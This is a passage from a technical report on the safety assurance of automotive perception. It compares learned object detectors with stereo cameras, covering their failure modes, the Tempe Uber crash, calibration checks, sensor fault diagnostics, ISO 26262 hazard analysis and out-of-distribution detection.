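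The stereo formula works because the error depends on a few quantities that an engineer can measure. A detector's output depends on the whole image, and a 768 by 768 pixel colour image contains about 1.8 million values. Testers can still plot the miss rate against a simple measure such as a person's height in pixels, and the detector will generally miss more of the people who appear smaller. But the curve describes only the people in the test images. Two pedestrians of equal height in pixels can get different results because of their clothes, their posture or the wall behind them.

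Misses also arise at different points inside the network. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) identified five mechanisms that cause misses in common types of detector, and a single formula would have to cover all of them. For instance, the network may never propose a box around the person, or it may propose a good one and score it as background.

### Unfamiliar conditions

Training reduces errors on the training images but does not directly constrain the output for images unlike them. Engineers call a difference between road conditions and the training data distribution shift. Mahin and colleagues measured its effect by testing their clear-weather detectors, without retraining, on ACDC, a separate collection of driving scenes in bad weather and at night. The table gives the average precision of YOLO11m, the most accurate of the five detectors in clear weather.

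| Class | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | Objects in night images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 2,000 |
| Person | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 829 |
| Bus | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 57 |
| Truck | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.06 | 22 |

The figure for people fell by 35% at night. Recall dropped from 55% to 36%, so the detector found about 300 of the 829 people. The boxes it did produce were about as reliable as before (precision was 75% in clear weather and 74% at night), so someone looking only at those boxes would not have noticed a problem.

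The fall was largest for trucks, at 91%, but that figure is based on 22 trucks, of which the detector found five. More surprisingly, the average over the four classes was slightly higher in fog than in clear weather, although an engineer might expect fog to do serious harm because it lowers contrast.

These numbers show what can happen when a condition is missing from the training data. They do not apply to production cars, whose makers would include night scenes. The two collections also differ in cameras and places, not just weather, and those differences may account for some of the drop.

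Published results of this kind are hard to turn into a miss rate for a real car. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that researchers usually report average precision, although a car runs at one fixed threshold. Test sets of real bad-weather images are also small. Foggy Driving, for example, has 101 images.

### Objects outside the trained classes

A detector trained on four classes can only output those four. If a training photograph contains a deer that nobody has drawn a box around, the loss treats the deer as background, and training pushes the network to ignore it. *Detecting What Matters* (2025) gives a dead animal on the road and an object flying towards the car as examples of hazards outside the usual classes that a car must still react to. Adding more classes only partly solves the problem. According to *2COOOL* (2025), a workshop paper on unlabelled hazards,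 some driving datasets cover dozens of categories but still lack the rare examples needed to test for such hazards.

*Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (Mallak and Maalouf, 2026) tested networks that steer a simulated car directly from the camera image. Replacing the cars in the scene with animals reduced performance by about 10%. This figure measures driving performance rather than the rate of missed animals, but it shows that the kind of object matters when the road stays the same.

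*Fail2Drive* (2026) extends this idea with a set of simulated driving tests. In training, the car meets only obstacles it can drive around. In one test, an object blocks the whole road, and in another, the obstacle is a wall printed with a picture of a road. A stereo camera should handle the wall well because the print gives the matching software plenty of texture, and the disparities correspond to a flat, upright surface whatever the picture shows.

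### Incidental features

Training rewards any pattern that reduces the loss, including patterns that have nothing to do with the object. If nearly all pedestrians in the training images are standing on a pavement, the pavement becomes useful evidence for a pedestrian. The detector then does well on test images from the same source, and the problem appears only when somebody walks along a road without a pavement.

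A network's reliance on shortcuts is hard to distinguish from ordinary distribution shift, because a change of scene usually alters both the object and its surroundings. Mallak and Maalouf came close to separating the two by changing one factor at a time. Changing from a rural to an urban scene reduced their simulated drivers' performance by about 31%, as much as changing from day to night. Some changes of season also caused drastic drops, although the season alters leaves, colours and light far more than the course of the road, so the networks must have been relying partly on scenery. They had also learned from few drives (14 recordings in the larger training sets), which makes such shortcuts more likely. Track tests in which cars failed to brake for a dummy in reflective clothing suggest that production systems can have a similar weakness.

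### Small and deliberate changes

An attacker can reuse the calculation that trains a network, but adjust the image's pixels to increase the error instead of adjusting the network's parameters to reduce it. Changing a pixel's brightness by one step out of 255 is invisible. But if an attacker changes all 1.8 million values in an image, each in the direction that lowers the score for "person", the combined effect can make the person disappear from the output. Mohseni and colleagues note that changes too small for the human eye can fool a neural network, and they treat deliberate attacks as a security matter, separate from safety.

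A detector's output can also flip without an attack. *Unsupervised Hard Example Mining from Videos for Improved Object Detection* (2018) described "detector flicker", where a pedestrian detector produced a false box in one video frame but not in the nearly identical frames before and after it. The detector could also miss a real person for a single frame. Software that follows objects over several frames can hide most of this flicker, but it adds some delay. It can't hide longer flicker, as in the Tempe collision described below, where the label on one pedestrian alternated between two classes for more than a second.

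### Confident errors

A braking system could cope with many of these failures if the detector's scores fell whenever it was likely to be wrong. Mohseni and colleagues report that neural networks' scores tend to be overconfident, and that a network can be wrong with high confidence when conditions change. This happens because training checks the scores only against the training images.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error. Testers sort the boxes into groups by score, find the gap in each group between the average score and the proportion of correct boxes, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of boxes in its group. If a group has an average score of 0.9 and 60% of its boxes are correct, its gap is 0.3. Mahin and colleagues found that the calibration error of one detector, DETR, rose from 0.44 in clear weather to 0.58 at night, and that of another, Faster R-CNN,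 rose from 0.20 to 0.28 in rain. The measure ignores the direction of the gap, so these figures show that the scores were unreliable, but not that they were too high. DETR was by far the least accurate of the five detectors even in clear weather.

The three YOLO detectors had calibration errors below 0.03 in every condition, so badly calibrated scores are not inevitable. But calibration error is measured only on the boxes a detector outputs, so it leaves out the people the detector misses. At night, YOLO11m had a calibration error of 0.014 but missed nearly two thirds of the people. Good calibration therefore helps more against false activations than against missed pedestrians.

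### Regressions after retraining

Retraining a detector on more data usually improves its average performance, but the new version may fail on images that the old one handled correctly. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) named these cases negative flips and defined the negative flip rate as the proportion of all test samples that go from right to wrong.

In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) measured how often an update makes a network misclassify photographs it previously classified correctly. Classifying photographs is a simpler task than finding objects in traffic. In one update on ImageNet, the error on the original classes fell from 25.55% to 22.32%, but 6.14% of the images flipped from right to wrong. For every 10,000 images, 937 became correct and 614 became wrong, while the change in the error rate shows only the net gain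 of 323. One cause is that adding classes narrows the margins between the existing ones. The researchers' training method reduced the flips but did not eliminate them.

Retraining a perception network can worsen driving even when the new network is just as accurate. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, trained the same network twice on the same simulated data, with different random starting values. The two versions mapped the scene almost equally well. But when the researchers connected the second version to driving software that had learned to work with the first, the driving score fell from 98.58 to 34.91 out of 100.

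The two networks encoded similar information differently, and the driving software could read only one of the encodings. Adding a small translation layer between perception and the driving software brought the score back to 98.51. The test used one simulated scenario, a right turn into dense traffic, and the result applies only to designs in which perception passes on its internal values. If perception passes on a list of objects and distances, as the older stereo systems did, the driving software can still use a new version, though that version may make different mistakes.

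### The collision in Tempe

One night in March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software had computed. The table draws on NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
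|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

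The perception error was that the system kept changing its classification of her and never classified her as a pedestrian. After the first radar detection, the classifications came from lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The system detected an object more than 100 metres away and tracked her until the impact.

Several design decisions made the changing labels dangerous. Each time the class changed, the software discarded the object's previous positions, so it could no longer determine that the pedestrian was moving sideways. It treated objects labelled "other" as stationary and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. By default, it did not predict that pedestrians might cross away from a crosswalk, though it could predict such a crossing from a person's speed if the label "pedestrian" lasted long enough.

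The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then withheld braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it was worried about false alarms. The software also limited braking to 7 m/s² and would not brake hard just to make a collision less severe. When it detected the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the woman. If the car had braked at that limit immediately, it would have hit her at roughly 28 km/h instead of 63 km/h, ignoring the time the brakes take to build up pressure. At 0.92 g, which the police found the car could reach on that road, it would have stopped just short of her.

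Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming that the sensors worked ideally. Volvo's system would have braked 1.4 seconds before impact, only slightly earlier than Uber's software detected the emergency. It would have avoided the collision in 17 of the variations and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three.

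The third group of errors concerns supervision. The operator had been looking down for most of the last six seconds before the crash, and the NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight of operators among the contributing factors. Uber had gone from two people per car to one a few months earlier.

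Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators regularly met people crossing away from crosswalks, but neither the repetition nor the reports led to a fix in time. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes. That brings it closer to the older stereo approach, which measures an obstacle's position and size before classifying it. The car had a pair of stereo cameras, but the woman becomes visible in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before impact, so stereo might have measured her distance later than the lidar did.

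### Stereo systems that fail in similar ways

Many newer stereo systems use a trained network to compute disparity, and these networks also become less accurate on unfamiliar scenes. Researchers often train them on computer-generated images, where the true disparity of every pixel is known, and then test them on KITTI, a set of real street scenes. *STEREOFLOW* (2026) reports that one network, DEFOM-Stereo, was off by more than three pixels on 4.9% of the KITTI pixels after training only on artificial scenes. *WAFT-Stereo* (2026) reports an error rate of 1.41% for the same network after further training on KITTI. The two figures come from different parts of KITTI, so the comparison is rough. With the 350 mm baseline and 1,000-pixel focal length used earlier, a three-pixel error could place an object 50 metres away at 87.5 metres.

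Weather affects these networks too. *ZeroStereo* (2025) compared two versions of a network on real driving images, and both did poorly in rain. Progress is fast, however. The network in *MonSter++* (2025) had an average error across four weather conditions 45% lower than that of FoundationStereo, a leading rival. Bad weather also makes the error harder to measure, because lidar, the usual source of reference distances, also works poorly in rain, fog and snow (*RobuSTereo*, 2025).

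A learned stereo system still computes distance as fB/d, and a camera turned by 0.01° still causes the same shift in disparity. But the disparity error σ_d, which an engineer could once treat as a property of the camera and the matching rule, now also depends on the training data. A trained network may also fill in blank surfaces, as global matching does, but its guess comes from the training images. *ZeroStereo* reports that its network reconstructed complete walls and road surfaces in such places.

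Matching by fixed rules has its own failures that geometry doesn't predict. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, in *UnrealStereo* (2018), used a game engine to vary one property of a scene at a time. They made a television screen gradually shinier, and changes that a person would barely notice caused large errors in a leading stereo method of the time. This resembles the way a small change can flip a detector's output. The difference is that the researchers could name the assumption the screen had broken, which is that a surface looks equally bright from both cameras. They could do the same for glass, blank walls and fences. Engineers can list such causes in advance. (Zhang and colleagues also mention a trained network that did well on shiny surfaces once it had trained on similar scenes.)

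So the dividing line is within the stereo system, between the distance formula and the matching, rather than between stereo cameras and learned perception.

### Whether detecting more makes up for it

Learned perception may still be safer overall. Passengers and pedestrians care about how many collisions happen, and a system that misses fewer people is better even if nobody can explain its remaining misses. Hand-written rules, such as Honda's size limits for pedestrians, could miss people too.

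Learned systems are also improving quickly. In a simulation by Uber, the software of September 2018 classified the Tempe pedestrian correctly 88 metres away, six months after the earlier version had failed to do so at any distance. Mallak and Maalouf found that networks using features from large models pre-trained on internet-scale data succeeded in 84% to 88.5% of unfamiliar conditions on average, against 57.2% for the best network without them. (The most successful needed more than two seconds per image, which is far too slow for a car, but the 84% version was only 2.4 times slower than the basic network.)

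This argument is sound if the manufacturer knows the miss rate in the conditions that matter. Suppose an old detector misses 3% of pedestrians by day and 10% at night, while a new one misses 1% by day and 20% at night. If a tenth of encounters happen at night, the new detector misses 2.9% of pedestrians overall and the old one 3.7%. If three tenths happen at night, the new detector misses 6.7% and the old one 5.1%. These figures are invented, but the measurements above give reason to expect uneven changes like this. A better average justifies a new detector only for the mix of conditions used to calculate it, so the manufacturer has to measure that mix as well as the detector's performance.

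### What decides whether a stereo practice carries over

Four properties decide whether a practice that worked for stereo cameras will give similar evidence for learned perception.

The first is a written specification. An engineer can specify what a stereo matching program should compute and review the code against that specification line by line. For a trained detector, labelled images replace much of the specification, and nobody can check that the network learned what its designers intended. Mohseni and colleagues cite an analysis which found that about 40% of the software methods in ISO 26262 do not apply to machine learning. The other methods still apply, as do requirements on the whole car, such as stopping before it reaches a dummy.

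A few measurements can stand for many when performance varies predictably between the tested conditions. With correct matches and aligned cameras, a stereo distance error of 1.8 metres at 50 metres implies an error of about 0.9 metres at 35 metres, so testers don't need to measure every distance. For learned driving, Mallak and Maalouf found that the effects of different changes do not add up. Some pairs of changes partly cancelled out, while certain combinations of season and time of day were especially harmful. Their five factors (scene, season, weather, time of day and type of road user) have 2 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 96 combinations. Testing each factor separately leaves most of these unexamined, and real roads vary in many more ways.

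When a stereo camera fails because of a physical cause, such as a bent mount, a blank wall or a dirty lens, engineers can reproduce the failure, build a check for it and confirm the repair. Some failures of learned perception also have physical causes, such as darkness, which removes information from any image. But when a detector finds one person and misses another of the same size in the same light, there may be no physical difference to look for. Camera diagnostics therefore remain useful when a trained detector is added, but they cover a smaller share of the possible failures.

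Stability across versions determines how long evidence stays valid. If a supplier changes the lane software in a rule-based system and leaves the distance code alone, earlier distance tests still apply. Retraining a network can change its output on any image, even one unrelated to the new training data. A manufacturer can run each new version on its stored test images to catch negative flips, which are images the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. It cannot rerun years of ordinary driving unless the cars recorded it.

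## Qualifying the camera: calibration, diagnostics and hardware safety

A stereo unit leaves the factory with stored calibration values that describe its two lenses and the position of one camera relative to the other. Its distance measurements are right only while those values match the hardware, which years of heat, vibration and repairs can shift. Much of the evidence that a unit is fit for a car therefore concerns calibration. The rest concerns the electronics, especially whether the system detects a failed part before the failure makes the car brake for no reason.

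### Calibration at the factory

The maker uses the same target photographs to calculate the lens coefficients and the alignment of the two cameras. The patent *Self-Rectification of Stereo Camera* includes a step that uses objects at known distances to obtain a reference value for the sideways angle between the cameras, which affects measured distance the most. After installation, the car maker also has to determine which way the pair points relative to the car, typically using a target at a marked spot in front of the car.

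Bansal and colleagues calculated how much misalignment a unit with cameras 18 cm apart could tolerate and still measure the distance to a car 10 metres away to within a metre. In simulation, they turned the cameras by up to 1° about each axis to represent loose manufacturing, and a checkerboard calibration recovered the angles to within 0.01° to 0.02°. The rest of the allowance was for movement after the unit left the factory: 0.05° sideways (yaw), 0.18° up or down (pitch) and 0.06° of twist (roll). These limits only suit short distances. With the same cameras, a sideways turn of 0.05° would cause an error of roughly 12 metres in the measured distance to a car 50 metres away, so a unit for motorway braking has to stay aligned far more precisely.

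The effect of heat on measured distance depends on how evenly the heat spreads. An aluminium beam 350 mm long grows by about 0.5 mm when it warms by 60°C, which lengthens the baseline by 0.14%. *High-Precision Online Markerless Stereo Extrinsic Calibration* (2019) points out that the distance error rises only in proportion to the baseline error. The measured distance to a car 50 metres away would therefore be off by 7 cm. If sunlight instead makes the front of the beam 1°C warmer than the back, and the beam is 20 mm thick and free to bend, its ends turn by about 0.023° relative to each other and the error for the same car is 2.9 metres. Both distance errors are calculated for a plain bar, not measured on a product. A supplier that only heats the unit evenly in a chamber would miss the larger error, so the test also needs a lamp on one side while the unit measures a target at a known distance.

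Vibration can turn the cameras too, and much faster. *High-Definition 5MP Stereo Vision Sensing for Robotics* (2026) tracked two cameras mounted 1.2 metres apart on a car driving on a highway and found that the angles between them changed significantly from one frame to the next. A short, stiff unit should move much less, but if its angles also change from frame to frame, a calibration averaged over minutes can't follow them.

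### Recalibration after repairs

*Calibration Research Tips* (2021), from I-CAR, a US organisation that trains collision repairers, lists the jobs after which Subaru requires a workshop to recalibrate EyeSight. The list covers removing or replacing the camera, the windscreen or suspension parts, and any wheel alignment.

The cameras look through the windscreen, which bends light, so if replacement glass is slightly different in front of one camera, the effect is similar to turning that camera. Suspension and wheel alignment work doesn't change the angle between the cameras, but it can change where the pair points relative to the road or the car's direction of travel. If the pair points 1° to the side, a car 50 metres ahead appears 87 cm to the side of its true position, so a car in the next lane could appear to be partly in the braking path.

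Subaru's service manuals, which I-CAR quotes, also require adjustment after a minor collision, even if no warning light is on. Subaru evidently does not rely on the car's own checks to find every displaced camera.

### What a vertical offset reveals

After rectification, matching points in the two images should lie on the same row. One continuous check is to measure how many rows apart the points are in several hundred good matches, such as the corners of number plates and window frames. This requires no calibration target and no knowledge of how far away the points are.

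The pattern of offsets indicates what has moved. The table gives calculated values for a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a 350 mm baseline. The corner value is for a point 600 pixels to the side of the image centre and 300 above it.

| Change | Vertical offset | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| One camera tilts by 0.1° (pitch) | About 1.7 pixels everywhere | Poorer matching, with little bias in distance |
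| One camera twists by 0.1° (roll) | None in the centre, about 1 pixel at 600 pixels to either side | Wrong distances near the top and bottom of the image |
| One camera turns sideways by 0.1° (yaw) | None in the centre, 0.3 pixels in the corner | A car at 50 m appears at 40 or 67 m |
| The baseline grows by 0.14% | None | A car at 50 m is out by 7 cm |
| Both cameras turn together | None | The right distance in the wrong direction |

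The check is thus weakest for the most harmful misalignment. A sideways turn shifts points almost entirely along the row, the direction in which matching points normally differ between the two images. It also shifts points in the corners off the row, but a turn of 0.01°, which already matters at 50 metres, moves them by only 0.03 pixels. Software could detect this shift by averaging thousands of matches, unless a small error in the lens model produces a similar pattern.

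That may explain why makers of self-calibration software can still report recovering the sideways angle. According to the *DriveWorks SDK Reference*, NVIDIA's software calibrates the second camera's orientation fully from matched points, but its position only up to scale, so the baseline length has to come from a stored value. NVIDIA collects the estimates from many image pairs in histograms and tests the method by checking whether short stretches of driving reproduce a reference value built from several hours of data. This shows that the result is repeatable, but if the reference comes from the same method, the test would miss an error common to both.

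Counting matches can also miss calibration errors. *Correcting Decalibration of Stereo Cameras in Self-Driving Vehicles* (2020) uses the number of pixels that the matching software recovers as an indirect measure of calibration, and adjusts the alignment to increase that number. The resulting alignment may not be the true one. The researchers saw no obviously bad solutions in the disparity images, but these images still look normal when a camera is turned slightly sideways.

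The system needs a distance or movement measured outside the image pair to find the sideways error reliably. *Object-Centric Stereo Ranging for Autonomous Driving* (Huang, 2026) describes a system that searches for the vertical offset that yields the most matches, then uses radar distances to correct the disparity. The car's own movement is another reference. If the car has travelled 10 metres, as measured from its wheels, a parked van ahead should be 10 metres closer. *Continuous Stereo Self-Calibration by Camera Parameter Tracking* (Dang, Hoffmann and Stiller, 2009) compares the row check with methods that follow points through a sequence of images.

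But movement helps only if it is varied enough. *Continuous Stereo Self-Calibration on Planar Roads* estimates the position and angle of both cameras relative to the car, and finds that these can all be determined only when the car both travels and rotates in two independent ways. On paved roads a car hardly pitches or rolls, so a smooth motorway, where long-range accuracy matters most, is a poor place to recalibrate.

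A maker also has to decide how much misalignment the software may correct by itself. Small corrections keep the camera working when the car gets hot. A large or growing correction suggests a loose mount, and it is safer to switch off the functions that rely on the camera and send the driver to a workshop.

### Blocked and blinded cameras

Having two cameras helps a stereo unit detect dirt, because mud rarely covers both in the same way. A region that is sharp in one image and blurred in the other suggests a dirty windscreen. Mud also stays in the same place in the image while the scene moves with the car's motion. To detect low sun, the software can count the pixels that have reached maximum brightness.

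Fog is harder to detect because it lowers the contrast of both images equally. An empty road at night or a plain wall also produces few matches between the two images, although nothing blocks the view. The software therefore has to wait for the condition to persist. The wait must be long enough that the system doesn't switch itself off on dark roads, but short enough that the driver doesn't keep relying on it when the cameras' view is obscured.

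When the camera's view is obscured, the system usually withdraws the affected functions, gives the driver the warning that Regulation 152 requires, and resumes when the view clears. According to I-CAR, EyeSight has a "Stereo Camera Temporary Stop" message as well as its warning light. Switching off these functions counts as safe because a person is driving, but it removes automatic braking in the weather when the driver is most likely to need it. It would not be a safe response in a car without a driver.

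### Faults inside the image sensor

Thousands of individual failures in an image sensor could corrupt the picture, according to the chip maker onsemi in *Evaluating Functional Safety in Automotive Image Sensors* (2018). The table groups the main ones and gives a check for each.

| Fault | What the software receives | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen frame | An old picture | A counter that advances with each new frame |
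| Missing rows or columns | A picture of the wrong size | Counting the rows and pixels |
| Repeated or reordered rows | A picture of the right size with the wrong contents | Monitoring of the row-addressing circuit inside the sensor |
| Stuck or noisy pixels | False bright or dark spots | Tests of the sensor's analogue circuits, or comparison with neighbouring pixels |
| Faulty conversion to digital values | Missing or distorted brightness levels | Tests of the analogue circuits |
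| Corruption on the cable | Altered values | A checksum sent with the data |
| Altered memory or settings | For example, the wrong exposure | Reading the contents back at intervals, or error-correcting memory |

Counting the rows in an image reveals a missing row, but not if a repeat of another row has taken its place. onsemi considers it virtually impossible for the receiving computer to verify that the rows arrive in the right order. A stereo system may make a repeated row somewhat easier to detect, because that row no longer matches the corresponding row from the other camera.

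In another common check, the sensor sends a fixed test picture, and the computer compares it with the expected values. This mostly tests the transmission, because the picture bypasses much of the circuitry that captures light. The camera also cannot capture the road while sending the test picture. Analogue circuits occupy more than half of most modern sensors, so a supplier who tests only the digital part leaves much of the sensor untested.

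Suppliers express the quality of their checks as diagnostic coverage, the proportion of dangerous failures that the checks catch. onsemi criticises manufacturers who take this figure from the guidance table in ISO 26262 according to the type of check, without measuring how well their own version works. The alternative is fault injection, in which engineers deliberately introduce a fault and see whether the check responds. A sensor with over 1.5 million logic gates has too many possible faults to try them all, but a random sample is enough for an estimate. About 385 faults give a margin of error of five percentage points or less at 95% confidence. (onsemi sells sensors with built-in checks and has an interest in this argument, though the statistics are sound.)

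This evidence is unusually good for machine perception because the list of circuits is finite, engineers can sample it at random, and the result applies to every chip of the same design.

### A worked hazard analysis for unwanted braking

An ISO 26262 analysis begins with the car's behaviour and works down to the camera. For example, a fault might make an AEB system brake at 9 m/s² on a clear motorway. The car is travelling at 120 km/h, with another car one second, or 33 metres, behind. If the following driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the cars collide about 3.2 seconds after the first car starts braking, with a speed difference of 49 km/h.

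A team might rate this as follows:

- **Severity S2.** Severe injuries are likely, but the people involved will probably survive.
- **Exposure E4.** The standard's guidance uses E4 for situations that take up more than 10% of driving time, and on busy motorways close following is common.
- **Controllability C3.** Fewer than 90% of drivers would be able to avoid the harm.

The numbers add up to 9, so the hazard gets ASIL C. A different team could argue that cars follow this closely for less than a tenth of driving time, rate the exposure E3, and get ASIL B from the same facts.

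The team then writes a safety goal, for example that unnecessary braking must not slow the car by more than 20 km/h at motorway speeds. With that limit, a driver behind who reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 5 m/s² would use up about 10 metres of the 33-metre gap.

ISO 26262 allows the team to divide an ASIL C requirement between two sufficiently independent parts, one developed to ASIL B and the other to ASIL A. The camera unit could take the ASIL B share and must not request braking based on faulty data. A separate brake controller could take the ASIL A share and end any request once the car has lost 20 km/h. Each part has to achieve the goal alone, so a single failed power supply must not disable both. onsemi likewise describes building an ASIL C system around an ASIL B image sensor. A drawback of the 20 km/h limit is that it would also apply in a real emergency on the motorway.

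For the camera, this leads to requirements such as these:

- Detect a fault that could create a false obstacle and withdraw the braking request in time. At 9 m/s², the car loses 20 km/h in about 0.6 seconds. If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to release, 0.4 seconds remain for everything else. A sensor that runs at 60 frames a second and reports a fault within one frame uses only 17 milliseconds of that.
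- Keep undetected failures that could directly cause the hazard below 10% of the hardware's total failure rate, which is the target for ASIL B. Dividing the requirement does not relax the hardware target for the whole function, which stays at the 3% for ASIL C.
- Protect the stored calibration with a checksum, and stop requesting braking if the measured alignment leaves its permitted range.
- Switch off and warn the driver when any of these checks fails.

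All four concern something that has broken or moved. If a reflection on a wet road makes a camera with no fault detect a false obstacle, the car still brakes on the motorway, and the driver behind has the same 33 metres. That cause falls under ISO 21448, not ISO 26262.

### Bosch's ASIL B statement

Bosch's 2015 press text on its stereo camera, reposted by the trade site eMove360, states that the camera "meets the stringent ASIL B safety requirement according to ISO 26262" and that this is relevant for emergency braking. Bosch's British release on the same camera omits that statement. Neither text identifies an assessor or the hazards behind the grade, so outsiders can't tell whether Bosch's reasoning resembled the example above.

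The statement is still meaningful because the Land Rover Discovery Sport used this camera for emergency braking without a radar to confirm obstacles, so a camera fault could directly affect braking. Working to ASIL B would have required Bosch to analyse such faults and build in checks for them.

But an ASIL does not specify a detection rate, a range or a rate of false activations. The calculated distance error for this camera, about 3.8 metres at 50 metres, would be the same at ASIL D. The evidence of performance in Bosch's text comes from Euro NCAP's tests, which rated the car's emergency braking "good". A buyer of a learned camera with an ASIL B label would need more evidence of this kind, separate from the label.

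### The specification for industrial machinery

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) has a separate specification, IEC 61496-4-3, for stereo cameras that watch a zone around an industrial machine and stop the machine when a person enters. The current edition, IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2022), replaced IEC (2015). The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Safety of Machinery* (2024) adopts the current text unchanged.

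The test objects are plain shapes. A cylinder 14 mm across stands for a finger, cones of various sizes for a hand, an arm and a leg, and a sphere of up to 200 mm on a thin rod for a whole body. The supplier has to show that the camera detects them in black, white, grey and reflective versions. A grey object against a grey background tests low contrast. The tests cover objects near and far, in the centre and corners of the image, and at speeds up to 1.6 m/s, a brisk walking pace.

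The camera must detect the test object inside the detection zone with a probability of at least 1 − 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, which allows about one miss in 3.4 million. Showing this by counting misses is infeasible because it would take some 10 million trials without one, so the supplier measures how much the position error scatters and adds a margin around the zone. If the errors follow a normal distribution, five standard deviations give the required probability. With a standard deviation of 2 cm, for example, the part of the margin that covers random error is 10 cm.

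So the tiny miss rate is an extrapolation from a modest number of measurements. It is reasonable given the geometry and the assumption that gross matching errors don't occur. The specification deals with those errors separately: the supplier must analyse which repeating background patterns, such as checkerboards and grids, could cause them, and test the worst case.

The required responses to faults are strict:

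- If dirt on the window or a repeating pattern degrades detection, the machine must receive a stop signal within 5 seconds.
- The tester covers each window in turn, first with a 10 mm spot and then completely. The camera must either keep its full detection capability or switch off within 5 seconds, and restarting it must not clear the stop.
- The camera must detect drift or ageing that reduces detection below the stated level within 5 seconds, and then lock itself out.
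- After vibration and shock tests, the tester looks for displaced optical parts and checks that the detection zone has not moved. If movement of a part could impair detection, friction alone must not hold it in place.

The drafting committee was concerned about how much depends on specialist analysis. The first edition required an independent expert review, while the 2022 edition only recommends one.

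A machine behind a fence is an easier case than a road in several ways. The camera does not move, and the basic tests assume a known indoor background. The specification excludes moving installations and complex object classification, and states that outdoor use may need additional tests. A sphere can represent a person because the camera does not have to identify what has entered the zone.

A factory also loses some production to a false stop, but the stop seldom hurts anybody, so the supplier can set a generous margin. For the 350 mm stereo unit, a margin of five standard deviations would be about 20 metres at the distance where a car travelling at 100 km/h has to start braking. A car that braked 20 metres early would often brake for obstacles its driver was about to steer around. The time limits don't transfer to cars either, because a car at 50 km/h travels 69 metres in 5 seconds.

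### What carries over to a learned system

The frame counter, the cable checksum and the tests of the sensor's circuits work the same way whatever software receives the picture. The heat and vibration tests and the blockage checks do too, though a single camera has no second image for comparison. Processor checks also still apply, and a checksum of the network's stored parameters can confirm that the car is running the version its maker approved.

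The permitted limits on bad pixels may need new evidence. onsemi notes that advanced detection software can find objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, so a small cluster of bad pixels might matter. An engineer can work out which patches the cluster spoils when stereo matching follows fixed rules, but the maker of a trained detector has to add such faults to test images and measure the effect.

The grey sphere is not a useful test for a network trained to recognise pedestrians. Nothing in its training would make it respond to a sphere on a rod, and a response would reveal little about how well it recognises pedestrians.

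An alignment check also has no direct equivalent for a network, which has no correct position to measure against. The nearest counterpart is a detector of unfamiliar inputs, separate software that checks whether an image resembles the training data. If the image does not, the car can treat the network's output as unreliable. Henriksson and colleagues tested three such detectors on networks that sort small photographs into ten classes.

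The simplest uses the network's own confidence. The network produces a raw score v for each class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(class j) = exp(vⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(vᵢ)

The anomaly score is 1 minus the highest class probability. If one of ten classes has a raw score of 5 and the rest have 0, the highest probability is 0.94 and the anomaly score is 0.06. If the top raw score is 2 instead, the highest probability is 0.45 and the anomaly score is 0.55. The software rejects any image whose anomaly score exceeds a threshold.

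The researchers tested the detector on three kinds of unfamiliar image: photographs from another collection, pictures of house numbers, and random noise. They set the threshold so that the detector caught 95% of the unfamiliar images. The table shows how many familiar images it wrongly rejected.

| Network | Other photographs | House numbers | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 57% | 13% | 3% |
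| VGG16 | 60% | 31% | 98% |
| WRN-28 | 46% | 27% | 4% |
| WRN-40 | 58% | 28% | 24% |

A car could not use a check like this. At 20 frames a second, even a 3% false alarm rate means more than one false alarm every two seconds. Limiting them to one an hour would take a rate of about 0.0014%. Requiring several alarms in a row would help only somewhat, because successive frames are nearly alike.

ODIN, a more elaborate method, slightly alters each image and relies on the scores of familiar images changing more than those of unfamiliar ones. It produced fewer false alarms than the simple method in only 3 of the 12 comparisons, though the researchers did not tune it for each network. These results are from 2022 and cover small images and older networks, and some of the "other photographs" probably showed things much like the familiar classes. Newer methods may do considerably better on road scenes.

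VGG16 gave higher confidence scores to pure noise than to most real photographs, although the same check worked well on two of the other networks. This points to a difficulty that better methods will not necessarily remove, because nobody has a complete list of unfamiliar images. An engineer can test an alignment check by turning a camera through a known angle, and knows which angles are possible, but a miss rate measured on unfamiliar images applies only to the kinds that the testers thought of.

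The check also has to be measured again for each new version of the network. Henriksson and colleagues found that its performance rose and fell with the quality of the network it supervised, and that tuning it was a sensitive process. The check also detects unfamiliar images rather than wrong answers. A network may recognise a pedestrian in a snowstorm unlike anything in its training data, then miss one on an ordinary afternoon, in an image that no detector of unfamiliar inputs should reject.

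## Testing the braking and lane functions on a track

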